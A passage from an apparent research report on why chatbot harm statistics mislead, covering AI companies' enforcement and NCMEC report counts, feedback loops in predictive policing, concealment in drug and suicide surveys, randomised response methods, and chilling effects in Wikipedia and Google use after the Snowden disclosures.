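Companies also publish counts of their enforcement actions, which readers can easily mistake for measures of harm. Anthropic reports twice a year on the accounts it has banned and on the child sexual abuse material it has reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

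| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 (4% of appeals) | 421 items |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 (3%) | 613 items |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 (3%) | 5,005 items |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (11%) | 15,079 reports |

Anthropic described its detection method as hash matching alone when it reported 421 items (Anthropic, 2025) and 613 items (Anthropic, 2025). When it reported 5,005 items (Anthropic, 2026), it described the method as hash matching and "detection classifiers". Classifiers can flag images that nobody has catalogued, which hash matching can't, so they may have caused the eightfold rise from 613 to 5,005.

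The figures for the first half of 2026 make that doubtful. Anthropic (2026) attributed 12,614 of the 15,079 reports to hash matching and only 2,018 to the classifier for new material. If the classifier had contributed the same share in late 2025, it would have produced about 670 of the 5,005 items, and most of the rise must have come from something else. Claude may have had more users uploading more images, or Anthropic may have scanned more of its service or used longer lists of known files. Readers can't tell these explanations apart, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many files it scanned or how many people uploaded them. The latest figure also isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, since Anthropic now counts reports instead of pieces of content.

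The number of bans is even harder to interpret. It rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and misuse probably didn't grow that fast. Before its report for late 2025, Anthropic listed only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for enforcement. Since then, it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported countries, so the total can include people who used Claude from an unsupported country as well as fraudsters. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose from 3% to 11%, which may mean that Anthropic was banning more innocent people or that it had become more willing to reverse its decisions.

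The Blockchain.News headline about 67% of banned accounts is based on only 832 of them, a small fraction of these totals, so it is weak evidence about banned accounts overall. If the 67% figure applied to every account Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025, nearly a million accounts would have been involved in cyberattacks in those six months.

The growth in OpenAI's counts depends heavily on whether the unit is reports or pieces of content. In a letter on Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI said it made 947 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024, covering 3,252 pieces of content. For the first half of 2025, OpenAI counted 75,027 reports and 74,559 pieces of content. Reports rose 79-fold and pieces of content 23-fold, so much of the rise in reports came from each report covering less content. OpenAI also says that it may report the same user or file more than once, and that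 the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. According to WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), the company linked the rise to greater capacity for reviewing material.

A single company's decision to search can change a national figure. NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning the data it used to train its AI models. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that the 380,000 Amazon reports from the first half of the year all concerned known images of real victims, and none of the material was AI-generated. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon told NCMEC when setting up the reporting channel in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make the reports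 useful to investigators.

By contrast, NCMEC counted just over 7,000 reports of users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material, and a little over 30,000 of users trying to make it. As a measure of what users do with AI, the 1.5 million figure is about 40 times too high.

### Feedback loops in policing

Enforcement records can also mislead the organisation that keeps them. Researchers have studied this in predictive policing, which uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers.

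The software sends officers to the areas where police have recorded the most crime. The officers find some crime there and add it to the records. They add no observations from areas they don't patrol, however much crime occurs there. The gap in recorded crime between patrolled and unpatrolled areas therefore grows, and the software becomes more likely to choose the same areas again.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 for drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran the PredPol program on historical police records and used public health data to build an artificial population of likely drug users for comparison. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reports that PredPol's predictions drifted far from the true crime rate and that the program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods. These were predominantly Black, according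 to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). Because this was a simulation, it shows what the software could do with Oakland's data but doesn't establish what officers there did.

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a model of one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits area A if the ball was red or area B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the officer can never learn from the records that the rates are equal. When a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the officer eventually spends almost every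 day in area B.

Calls from residents weaken the loop because people can report a crime where there is no patrol. The paper gives a formula for how the officer's visits end up divided between the two areas. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in the other, area A should get 48% of the visits. It gets 46% if residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight in the data, 38% if residents' reports have a tenth of the total weight, and 9% if they have a hundredth.

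Something similar could happen with the subjects of conversations. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that the company's experts review material only when a classifier has flagged it. If a company improves its classifiers with the cases its reviewers confirm, the classifiers will get better at finding the kinds of misuse they already recognise. A researcher who uses such a classifier will get a distorted ranking of harms. Suppose malware and romance fraud each occur in 0.5% of conversations, but the company has spent years looking for malware, so the classifier catches 90% of it and only 30% of the romance fraud. Ignoring false flags, the measured rates would be 0.45% and 0.15%, and malware would look three times as common as romance fraud.

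A chatbot company can avoid the feedback loop more easily than a police force can. Officers can't be everywhere, but software can easily check a random sample of all conversations. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer who chose areas at random would learn the true crime rates. Bans also remove offenders, so a subject that the company polices heavily could produce fewer cases. The urn model leaves out this effect, because finding a crime in it doesn't make the next one less likely.

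Chatbot companies probably get less help from outside reports, though. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with user reports. But the victim of a scam email usually doesn't know which chatbot wrote it, and the person who requested it won't report it. By the paper's formula, the loop is strongest when outside reports are scarce.

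### What investigators can find out

Researchers who had no contact with enforcement would make other mistakes. In the spam operation that Tamkin and colleagues described, the abuse became clear only when staff investigated the accounts. A classifier that read the conversations one at a time could have counted them all as harmless. Researchers who can't link accounts will also count one spammer with 200 accounts as 200 spammers.

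Appeals provide evidence of the opposite mistake, banning people who did nothing wrong. Researchers could study the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed in the first half of 2026 to learn what kinds of innocent behaviour lead to bans. This evidence would be incomplete, because there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans, and innocent people may have stopped using the service without appealing.

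The 2024 comparison of Clio with Anthropic's safety classifiers is an early example of what researchers can learn from enforcement data. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations and had Claude rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. For each cluster of similar conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means each measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

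The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence. They also flagged harmless conversations about choosing profile pictures, and the résumés and Dungeons & Dragons statistics mentioned earlier. A harm study that relied on the classifiers alone would have missed some of the explicit material and counted harmless conversations as harmful.

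The comparison is weaker as a test of accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers, so if a user disguised a harmful request well enough that both Claude and the classifiers missed it, the two would agree and the comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake. Averages can also match when individual judgements don't, since two programs could each flag 10% of a cluster but flag entirely different conversations. A missed flag also doesn't prove that the user got what they wanted, because Claude may have refused the request.

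To make the comparison, the researchers needed to see how the enforcement classifiers had judged the conversations in their sample, but Anthropic did not need to ban anyone. If a company kept research completely separate from enforcement, its researchers could not see those judgments.

Investigations are much better at finding false flags than missed harm because they usually begin with something that already looks suspicious. Reviewers can find that a flagged conversation was innocent, but they won't investigate one that never attracts attention. In the example where reviewers banned 8,000 fraudsters and cleared 990 innocent people, they made no mistakes but had no reason to look at the other 2,000 fraudsters.

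## Concealment in surveys on sensitive subjects

Counting the fraudsters a classifier misses requires an independent record of who they are. Survey researchers sometimes have such a record. For example, they can ask people whether they have taken cocaine, then test their urine and count how many of those who test positive had denied it. These studies are the best available evidence on how often people hide things when honesty could hurt them. However, answering a stranger's questions differs from asking a chatbot for help.

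### Embarrassment and fear of consequences

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviewed research on subjects such as illicit drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour. It found that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the design of the survey. The same person may therefore admit something on one form and deny it on another. If chatbot users behave similarly, the share of harm that a study detects could fall quickly after a change in enforcement, even if the classifier stayed the same.

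Tourangeau and Yan say that people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer and to avoid repercussions from third parties, which might include an employer or the police. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, also cite embarrassment and fear of sanctions. Enforcement mainly increases the fear of sanctions. For example, a company that starts reporting fraudsters to the police gives them more to fear without making fraud more shameful.

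Embarrassment can distort survey answers even when respondents face no threat of punishment. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite studies in which American respondents overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points, although nobody in the United States is punished for not voting. They also cite a meta-analysis in which 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. Drug users have reason to feel both shame and fear. The drug figures look larger partly because they are shares of drug users, while the turnout error is a share of all respondents.

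### Arrestees' answers and their urine tests

The largest set of checked answers comes from American jails. From 1987 the Drug Use Forecasting programme (DUF) interviewed people soon after their arrest and asked them for a urine sample. Its successors, ADAM and ADAM II, continued the work with breaks until 2013. Interviewers told the arrestees that the study was confidential and that nobody could connect their answers or test results to their names.

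In 2013, ADAM II staff interviewed 1,888 men in five areas and collected 1,681 urine samples. The *ADAM II 2013 Annual Report* (Hunt, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) compared the men's answers with their test results in two ways.

| Drug | All men whose answer matched the test | Men testing positive who admitted use | Men testing positive who denied use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 83% | 83% | 17% |
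| Methamphetamine | 95% | 63% | 37% |
| Heroin and other opiates | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Cocaine | 87% | 38% | 62% |

The interviews look reliable in the first column of figures because most men had not taken the drug in question and truthfully said so. But most of the men who had taken cocaine denied it. A harm study that reports only how often its classifier is right across all conversations can mislead in the same way.

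Some denials contradicted by a urine test may be true, because a drug can stay in the urine for longer than the period the question covers. *An Experiment to Enhance the Reporting of Drug Use by Arrestees* (Wish, Gray and Sushinsky, 1998) reports an experiment conducted in three cities in 1997. Among arrestees who tested positive for marijuana, 56% to 61% admitted using it in the past three days, but 79% to 83% admitted using it in the past month. Marijuana can show up in urine for 30 days, so many of the arrestees who denied use in the past three days may have been telling the truth. Cocaine is detectable for only a day or two, yet at least 40% of those who tested positive for it denied any use in the past month.

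Willingness to admit drug use also varied by city. Among men who tested positive for opiates in 2013, 65% admitted using them in Chicago and 22% in Atlanta. Hunt and colleagues also looked for changes over time at the ten original ADAM II sites, adjusting for arrestees' charges, ages and other characteristics. Admissions of marijuana, cocaine and heroin use fell sharply in Atlanta, while admissions of cocaine use rose in Portland.

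These shifts weaken a common defence of imperfect data. Rosenfeld and Decker, in *Discrepant Values, Correlated Measures*, argued that underreporting doesn't invalidate comparisons between cities or years if the ratio of admissions to positive tests is reasonably stable. The ratio wasn't stable in Atlanta, so interviews alone could have shown drug use falling there even if nobody had stopped using drugs.

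The urine tests are much weaker evidence of why people lied. Hunt and colleagues mention fear of the authorities, stigma and self-denial. Arrestees admitted marijuana use far more readily than cocaine use, but cocaine carried both more stigma and heavier penalties, so either stigma or fear of the authorities could explain the gap.

### What promises of confidentiality do

Wish and colleagues found that a longer assurance of confidentiality did not make arrestees more honest about drug use, although a convincing one should if fear makes people lie. Interviewers in Cleveland, Detroit and Houston gave some of the 2,009 arrestees, chosen at random, the usual short statement about confidentiality and gave the others a longer account of the safeguards and of what the urine test could detect. Among people who tested positive for cocaine, between 43% and 46% in every group admitted recent use.

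The researchers also tried asking for the urine sample before the interview, so that people would know a test was coming. In Cleveland, about 14% of arrestees admitted using crack in the past month when the interview came first, compared with 25% to 28% when the sample came first. The differences in Detroit and Houston were too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers finished the interview-first sessions before starting the others, so the Cleveland result may partly reflect a change in who was being arrested.

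The arrestees may not have believed either promise. The U.S. Army Research Institute (1993) observed that most Army surveys promised confidentiality or anonymity, although nobody knew how far soldiers believed these promises. Still, people's willingness to talk depends on more than how close the interviewer is to the authorities. The Houston interviewers in the 1997 experiment were medical staff affiliated with the police, yet in 1995 and 1996 Houston had the highest share of male cocaine users who admitted their use of any DUF site, at 65%.

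*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the results of many experiments and found that promises of confidentiality did not improve response in general, but did produce a small, statistically significant improvement when the data were sensitive. But Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) reported that elaborate assurances made people less willing to take part, perhaps because a long promise of protection suggests that there is something to fear.

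Couper, Singer and colleagues found in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* that specific information about the chance of disclosure changed neither people's stated willingness to take part in a hypothetical survey nor their participation in a real one. The effect became significant when the researchers spelled out the harm disclosure might do. A clause in a chatbot's usage policy is more like the information about risk. A news story about a man arrested after OpenAI reported his chats describes the harm, so it may change behaviour more.

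### When an admission can lead to action

Some researchers can't promise complete confidentiality because the law or their own ethical rules require them to report child abuse or a threat to life. UMass Amherst's *Mandatory Reporting* gives the university's researchers a consent-form sentence telling participants of one exception to confidentiality. Participants in these studies are in a similar position to users of a monitored chatbot, since most of what they reveal will have no consequences but certain admissions might.

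Chase, Beatty and Ondersma (2011), in *Randomized Trial of the Effects of Anonymity and Quasi Anonymity on Disclosure*, studied 150 women who had recently given birth. They randomly assigned the women to ordinary confidentiality, full anonymity, or an arrangement in which researchers collected identifying details but did not link them to the answers. Women in the anonymous group were more than twice as likely to disclose behaviour related to child maltreatment as those given ordinary confidentiality. Keeping names separate from answers had a similar but somewhat smaller effect, which is encouraging for researchers who need to follow people over time. The trial doesn't show how much of the concealment came from fear and how much from embarrassment, because anonymity protects people from both.

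In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality On Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, Anestis and Green (2015) gave the same US National Guard members two measures of suicidal thoughts. Answers to only one of them fed into a procedure for managing suicide risk. On that measure, 6.0% reported current suicidal thoughts. The overlap between the two sets of answers implies that about 9.5% did so on the other, so the reported rate was more than a third lower when an admission could lead to action.

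That comparison has two weaknesses. Of the people who reported suicidal thoughts on the separate measure, 61.5% denied them on the one tied to the procedure. But 39.0% of those who reported them on the tied measure denied them on the separate one, so much of the inconsistency must come from something other than fear, such as different wording. The researchers also gave everyone the two measures in the same order, so answering the first may have changed how some people answered the second.

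Therapy patients explain their motives more directly. Blanchard and Farber, in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked people who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists why they had done so. Seventy percent cited practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Shame also mattered, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* describes a survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy, 39% of whom had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts. They most often said they were concerned that the clinician would not keep it confidential.

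Fear of being reported can also keep people from seeking treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned* describes a study of Maryland laws that required therapists to report patients who admitted sexually abusing a child. Fred Berlin, the Johns Hopkins University psychiatrist who conducted the study, concluded that the laws led offenders to avoid treatment, so fewer offenders got help and fewer abused children were identified. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other changes in Maryland may have contributed. But if Berlin was right, a study of patients' disclosures would have shown less abuse because clinicians were hearing about less of it, even if the amount of abuse had not fallen.

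### Randomised response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect survey respondents that didn't require them to trust a promise of confidentiality. A survey might give each person two statements, "I have committed fraud" and "I have never committed fraud". The person privately uses a spinner, dice or cards to pick one, and says only whether it is true. The researcher doesn't know which statement the person was answering, but does know how often the device picks each one.

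Let q be the probability that the device picks the first statement, p the prevalence of fraud, as before, and y the share of people who answer "true". If everyone follows the instructions:

y = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The researcher rearranges this to find the prevalence:

p = (y + q − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have committed fraud and the device picks the first statement three times out of four. About 75 of the fraudsters will answer "true", and so will the roughly 225 of the other 900 who get the second statement. The share of "true" answers is then 30%, and the formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.5, or 10%. Anyone who answered "true" has only a 25% chance of being a fraudster, so the answer would be poor evidence against them.

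This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest answers to a direct question, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 12%. With randomised response it would run from about 4% to 16%, and the researcher would need roughly nine times as many people for the same precision. Estimating the prevalence of a rarer behaviour, at 1%, to within 0.4 percentage points would take about 190,000 people.

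The technique also fails if people don't follow the instructions. Some innocent people who get the statement "I have never committed fraud" will be reluctant to answer "true" in case it looks like a confession. If a tenth of everyone in the example answered "false" whatever the device picked, the share of "true" answers would fall to 27% and the estimated prevalence from 10% to 4%. If a quarter did so, the estimate would be below zero. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found this kind of worry in a series of nine experiments, reported in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. In several of them, randomised response produced lower estimates than asking directly.

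Other evidence favours randomised response. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) found in a laboratory that people answered truthfully more often with randomisation than without it. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues) combined 38 studies and concluded that the technique gives more valid data than conventional questions. Later researchers note that the technique still underestimates true prevalence.

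Only six of those 38 studies could check individual answers against the truth. The other 32 compared the results of different methods. Researchers usually assume that the higher estimate in such a comparison is more accurate, because people underreport bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable only if the method doesn't lead innocent people to give answers that count as admissions.

### False admissions and list experiments

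The crosswise model, a newer version of randomised response, replaces the dice with a harmless question for which the odds of a "yes" are known, such as whether the person's mother was born in the first three months of the year. The person says only whether their answers to the harmless question and the sensitive one are the same or different, so nobody has to say "true" to anything that sounds like a confession. The method often produces higher estimates than direct questions do.

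Some of the extra admissions are false. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, used the method to ask about conditions that almost none of their respondents could have had. The estimated rates were 8% for having received an organ transplant and 5% for having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Careless answers could explain this. People who pick "same" or "different" at random have an estimated rate of 50%, so if 16% of respondents answered that way, the overall estimate would be 8% even for a condition that nobody had.

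Höglinger and Jann tested several techniques on more than 6,000 people who played dice games online, where the researchers could find out who had cheated. One of them, the crosswise model, had a false-positive rate of 10%. If only 1% of people had committed fraud, that rate would make fraud look about 11 times as common as it was.

In a list experiment, researchers show one random group a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the first group's average is 1.6 and the second's is 1.7, the researchers estimate that the sensitive statement is true of 10% of people. Wolter and Diekmann (2020), in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, warn that list experiments, like the crosswise model, can count innocent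 people as guilty.

Blair and colleagues pooled list experiments from three decades and compared them with direct questions on the same subjects. The two methods' estimates typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects by close to zero. This suggests that people hide less in ordinary surveys than the arrestee studies might lead one to expect, though false admissions or careless answers could affect the comparison.

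An error of a few percentage points can be very large relative to a rare behaviour. If 5% of people have done something and 60% of them deny it, a direct question will give a figure of 2%. The error is only three percentage points, but the survey has missed most of the people who had done it. Most of the harms that chatbot researchers study are much rarer than 5%.

### What carries over to chatbots

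A survey respondent loses nothing by lying about cocaine, but a chatbot user who lies may not get the help they came for. Someone who wants to know whether cocaine is dangerous with their heart medicine has to mention the cocaine. The denial rates from the jail interviews therefore probably overstate how often people hide their drug use in conversations like that one. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a scammer, who can hide his purpose and still get a usable email.

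Therapy is a closer parallel, because patients also have something to gain by being honest. Even so, 39% of the young people with suicidal thoughts never told their clinicians about them. But a therapist knows who the patient is and can start the process of hospitalizing them, while many chatbot users may think of the company as distant and unlikely to act. Publicity about police referrals could make the company seem less distant.

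People may also feel less embarrassed in front of a machine. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within a day, so not all of those people were hiding something. If chatbots remove much of the embarrassment, users will tell them things they would keep from an interviewer, and fear of consequences will cause a larger share of the remaining concealment. Chatbot logs could then be more accurate than surveys while enforcement is light, but lose more of that accuracy when it tightens.

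ADAM II interviewers could promise arrestees that no answer would be traced to anyone, and most of the cocaine users still denied taking the drug. A chatbot company can't make that promise, and OpenAI tells its users that it may report some of them to the police. The comparison exaggerates the risk of concealment, though, because the arrestees were in jail and most chatbot users have no particular reason to think about the police.

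Concealment is also harder to detect in a chat than in a survey. Survey researchers ask everyone the same question, so they can compare each "no" about drug use with a urine test. Most users in chat logs were never asked a question, so someone who seeks help with insomnia and leaves out suicidal thoughts has given no answer to check. Researchers could put indirect questions to chatbot users in a separate survey.

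## Lawful reading and searching under surveillance

The arrestees who denied taking cocaine had something to hide, but people who have done nothing wrong may also change what they read and type when they learn that someone is watching. These people far outnumber wrongdoers in most harm studies. The best-known evidence of this change comes from Wikipedia and Google use after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance of phone and internet use.

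### Why innocent people might hold back

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American court cases of the 1950s and 1960s about anti-communist laws. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, credits the legal scholar Frederick Schauer with the first full theory of it, in 1978. In Schauer's account, people avoid lawful acts because they fear punishment and don't trust the legal system to recognise their innocence. A student who reads about bombs for an essay can't be sure an investigator would believe the explanation, and may decide the essay isn't worth the risk. Schauer admitted that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

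Another legal scholar, Daniel Solove, argued that people also hold back for reasons largely unrelated to prosecution. They may not want the state to label them as deviant, or may worry that records of their reading will leak. Penney preferred this explanation for his own findings, because he saw no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia. In later work he made conformity central to the theory, arguing that when people feel watched and are unsure what is allowed, they do what they think others find acceptable.

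The two accounts lead to different expectations about chatbots. If people mainly fear a legal mistake, they should avoid subjects that look criminal, such as explosives, and clear rules about police referrals should reassure them. If they mainly conform to social norms, they should also avoid embarrassing subjects such as sex or mental illness, and clearer rules about the police would help less.

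### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

Penney found 48 Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism category of a keyword list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. They ranged from "dirty bomb" and "jihad" to "Nigeria" and "pirates", and drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 people recruited online to rate the topics from 1 to 5. On average, they thought reading about the topics was unlikely to cause trouble with the government (1.95), but were somewhat more inclined to avoid them if they knew the government was watching (2.62). The avoidance score was 3.40 for car bombs and 2.10 for pirates.

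The articles averaged 2,775,709 views a month before the disclosures and 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney gives the drop as about 19.5%, though these two averages imply 19.0%. A comparison of averages can mislead if readership was already rising or falling, so he also used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

monthly views = starting level + (growth × months since January 2012) + step + (change in growth × months since June 2013)

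The last two terms apply only after the disclosures. The step measures the immediate drop, and the change in growth shows whether readership then recovered or kept falling.

Penney ran the same analysis on several groups of articles that he thought readers would have no reason to avoid. The percentages below come from his figures and show each step relative to the May 2013 level.

| Articles | Immediate drop | Statistically significant? | Trend after June 2013 |
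|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes | No significant change |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | 24% | Yes | From 41,421 more views each month to 26,092 fewer |
| 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Yes | From 26,130 more views each month to 12,030 fewer |
| 25 on domestic security | 3% | No | No significant change |
| 23 on domestic security, without two outliers | Over 19% | Yes, but not after a correction | No significant change |
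| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No | No significant change |
| 26 most popular | 7% | No | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes | No significant change |

Some news reports put the fall at 20%, and others at nearly 30%. The lower figure matches the simple comparison of averages, and the higher is closer to the immediate drop with the Hamas article included. Reporters may also have seen different numbers. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* describes the paper as forthcoming, and Penney revised it in September 2016, just over four months after posting it online.

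The Hamas article drew about 72,000 views in an ordinary month, but views spiked during two wars in Gaza, reaching 1,220,490 in July 2014. That was the second-to-last month of the study, so the spike raised the end of the trend line and hid any decline. Penney had good reason to remove the article, since the wars clearly caused the spikes, but his evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out that one article of the 48.

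Views also fell 15% across English Wikipedia, which may account for part of the immediate drop. Penney subtracts that 15% from his figure of just under 25% and is left with about 10 percentage points. That remainder is uncertain because his total for English Wikipedia includes mobile views and his figures for the terrorism articles don't.

The results for domestic security are a further problem. After Penney removed the pages on the United Nations and the FBI as outliers, readership of the other 23 domestic security articles fell by over 19%, compared with 26% for the most sensitive terrorism articles. He calls the 19% drop statistically insignificant in his text but marks it as significant in his table (p = 0.010). It stops being significant only after he corrects for the tendency of each month's readership to resemble the previous month's. Penney analysed each group separately and didn't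 test whether their drops differed. Judging by his standard errors, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### The dispute over the Wikipedia figures

The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The US Justice Department paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it, and Penney was an expert for Wikimedia.

Salzberg (2019) objected in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that only two of the 48 articles had their busiest month in May 2013, just before the disclosures. Thirty-five peaked earlier and eleven peaked later. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because monthly views vary so much that few articles would peak in any particular month even if the disclosures had reduced readership. If the peaks had fallen at random, about 26 would have come before June 2013, but 37 did. Readership was therefore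 generally lower in the later months, and the disagreement is about when the decline began and what caused it.

Salzberg's stronger point was that Penney's model also finds a significant break if the researcher sets the break in April or May. Interest in related articles surged after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The page on ammonium nitrate, a chemical that some reports linked to the bomb, had 138,363 views that month, compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May. As that interest faded, readership would have fallen by June even without any fear of surveillance. Penney left the ammonium nitrate page out of his group of 30 articles because of that extreme month. But he kept it in the group of 47, kept the page on jihad in both, and made no other adjustment for the bombing.

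In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney compared a break in June with breaks in March, April and May, and found that June fitted better in 46 of 48 tests. The result held without the articles on ammonium nitrate and jihad. He also pointed out that Salzberg had illustrated his case with articles such as "Nigeria" and "Pakistan", which hardly anyone considered sensitive. Views of the four most sensitive articles, including "car bomb" and "dirty bomb", had risen before June and fallen afterwards.

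Salzberg replied in the *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that those four articles had peaked in April. He also noted that a third of the 48 tests were duplicates, because Penney had counted total views and average views separately although they give the same result. More importantly, every test compared one single-break model with another, and not Penney's model with one that included news events and the time of year.

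The time of year could matter a great deal. Salzberg found that views of the 48 articles dipped in summer, and a Wikimedia witness said that views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dipped then because many people use it for school. Six of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before them. Penney saw no reason why people would read less about terrorism in summer, but students using Wikipedia less when school is out could explain it.

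The growth of mobile phones is another reason to doubt a lasting effect. Penney's figures for the articles covered only desktop views, while the mobile share of Wikipedia's traffic rose from about 12% to 32% during the study. If that shift was steady and applied to these articles, it would have reduced desktop views by about 0.9% a month after June 2013, compared with the decline of about 1.1% a month that Penney measured. A steady shift can't explain why the trend reversed in June, but it could explain most of the decline that followed.

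Salzberg also found that, after a rough adjustment for mobile use, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their 2012 to 2014 levels. This doesn't prove that readers had stopped worrying, because terrorist attacks in Europe and the United States had increased interest in the subject. A fixed list of topics also becomes outdated. The department's 2011 keywords didn't include the Islamic State, whose article averaged more than 600,000 views a month from July 2015.

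The court settled none of this. It dismissed the case because going further would have exposed secret information, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Appeals Court Dismisses Challenge to NSA Internet Surveillance*. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) praised how carefully Penney had justified his methods and checked his results, but the objections about Boston, summer and mobile phones all suggest that he overestimated the effect. On the other hand, much of the Snowden coverage was about terrorism, which may have made people more curious about these articles and hidden some of the avoidance. Fear of surveillance may well have reduced readership, but probably by a tenth or less, and the study can't show for how long.

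### Google searches after the same disclosures

The design of the Wikipedia study came from research on Google. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, followed 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. Many of the terms came from the same Homeland Security list. The researchers had people rate how sensitive each term was and used popular searches as a comparison. According to Penney, searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5%, and the data ended in mid-December 2013, about six months after the disclosures.

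Marthews and Tucker used Google Trends, which gives a term's share of all searches on a scale from 0 to 100, not the number of searches. A term's share can fall because people search more for other things. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes a small but definite change in the United States, where searches for terms that might interest the government fell slightly while total searches kept rising. It calls the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

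Accounts of the study disagree about whether searches changed in other countries, probably because the paper went through several versions. StatsChat reported a change only in the United States. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, which covered a 2015 version, reported a smaller but significant decline elsewhere too. Priceonomics reported that users abroad cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", but Americans didn't. The American pattern fits Schauer's theory better than Solove's, because people avoided searches that might get them into trouble with the government but kept making ones that might embarrass them. The pattern abroad looks more like a general worry about exposure.

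The 5% figure is tentative. According to Salzberg, a 2017 version of the paper that adjusted for more factors appears to show a smaller drop that was no longer statistically significant. Penney describes a study by Sören Preibusch of Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures but that the changes "faded quickly". His data ended in January 2014. Together, the search studies suggest a small effect that may have lasted only weeks or months.

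Neither the Google study nor the Wikipedia study could follow individual people, so a 5% fall could mean that everyone searched slightly less or that one person in twenty stopped completely. Some people may have typed the same words into another search engine or read about the subject on another site. In a harm study, a small loss spread evenly across users would hardly change who is in the sample, but losing one profession completely could change it a lot.

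### What people say they avoid

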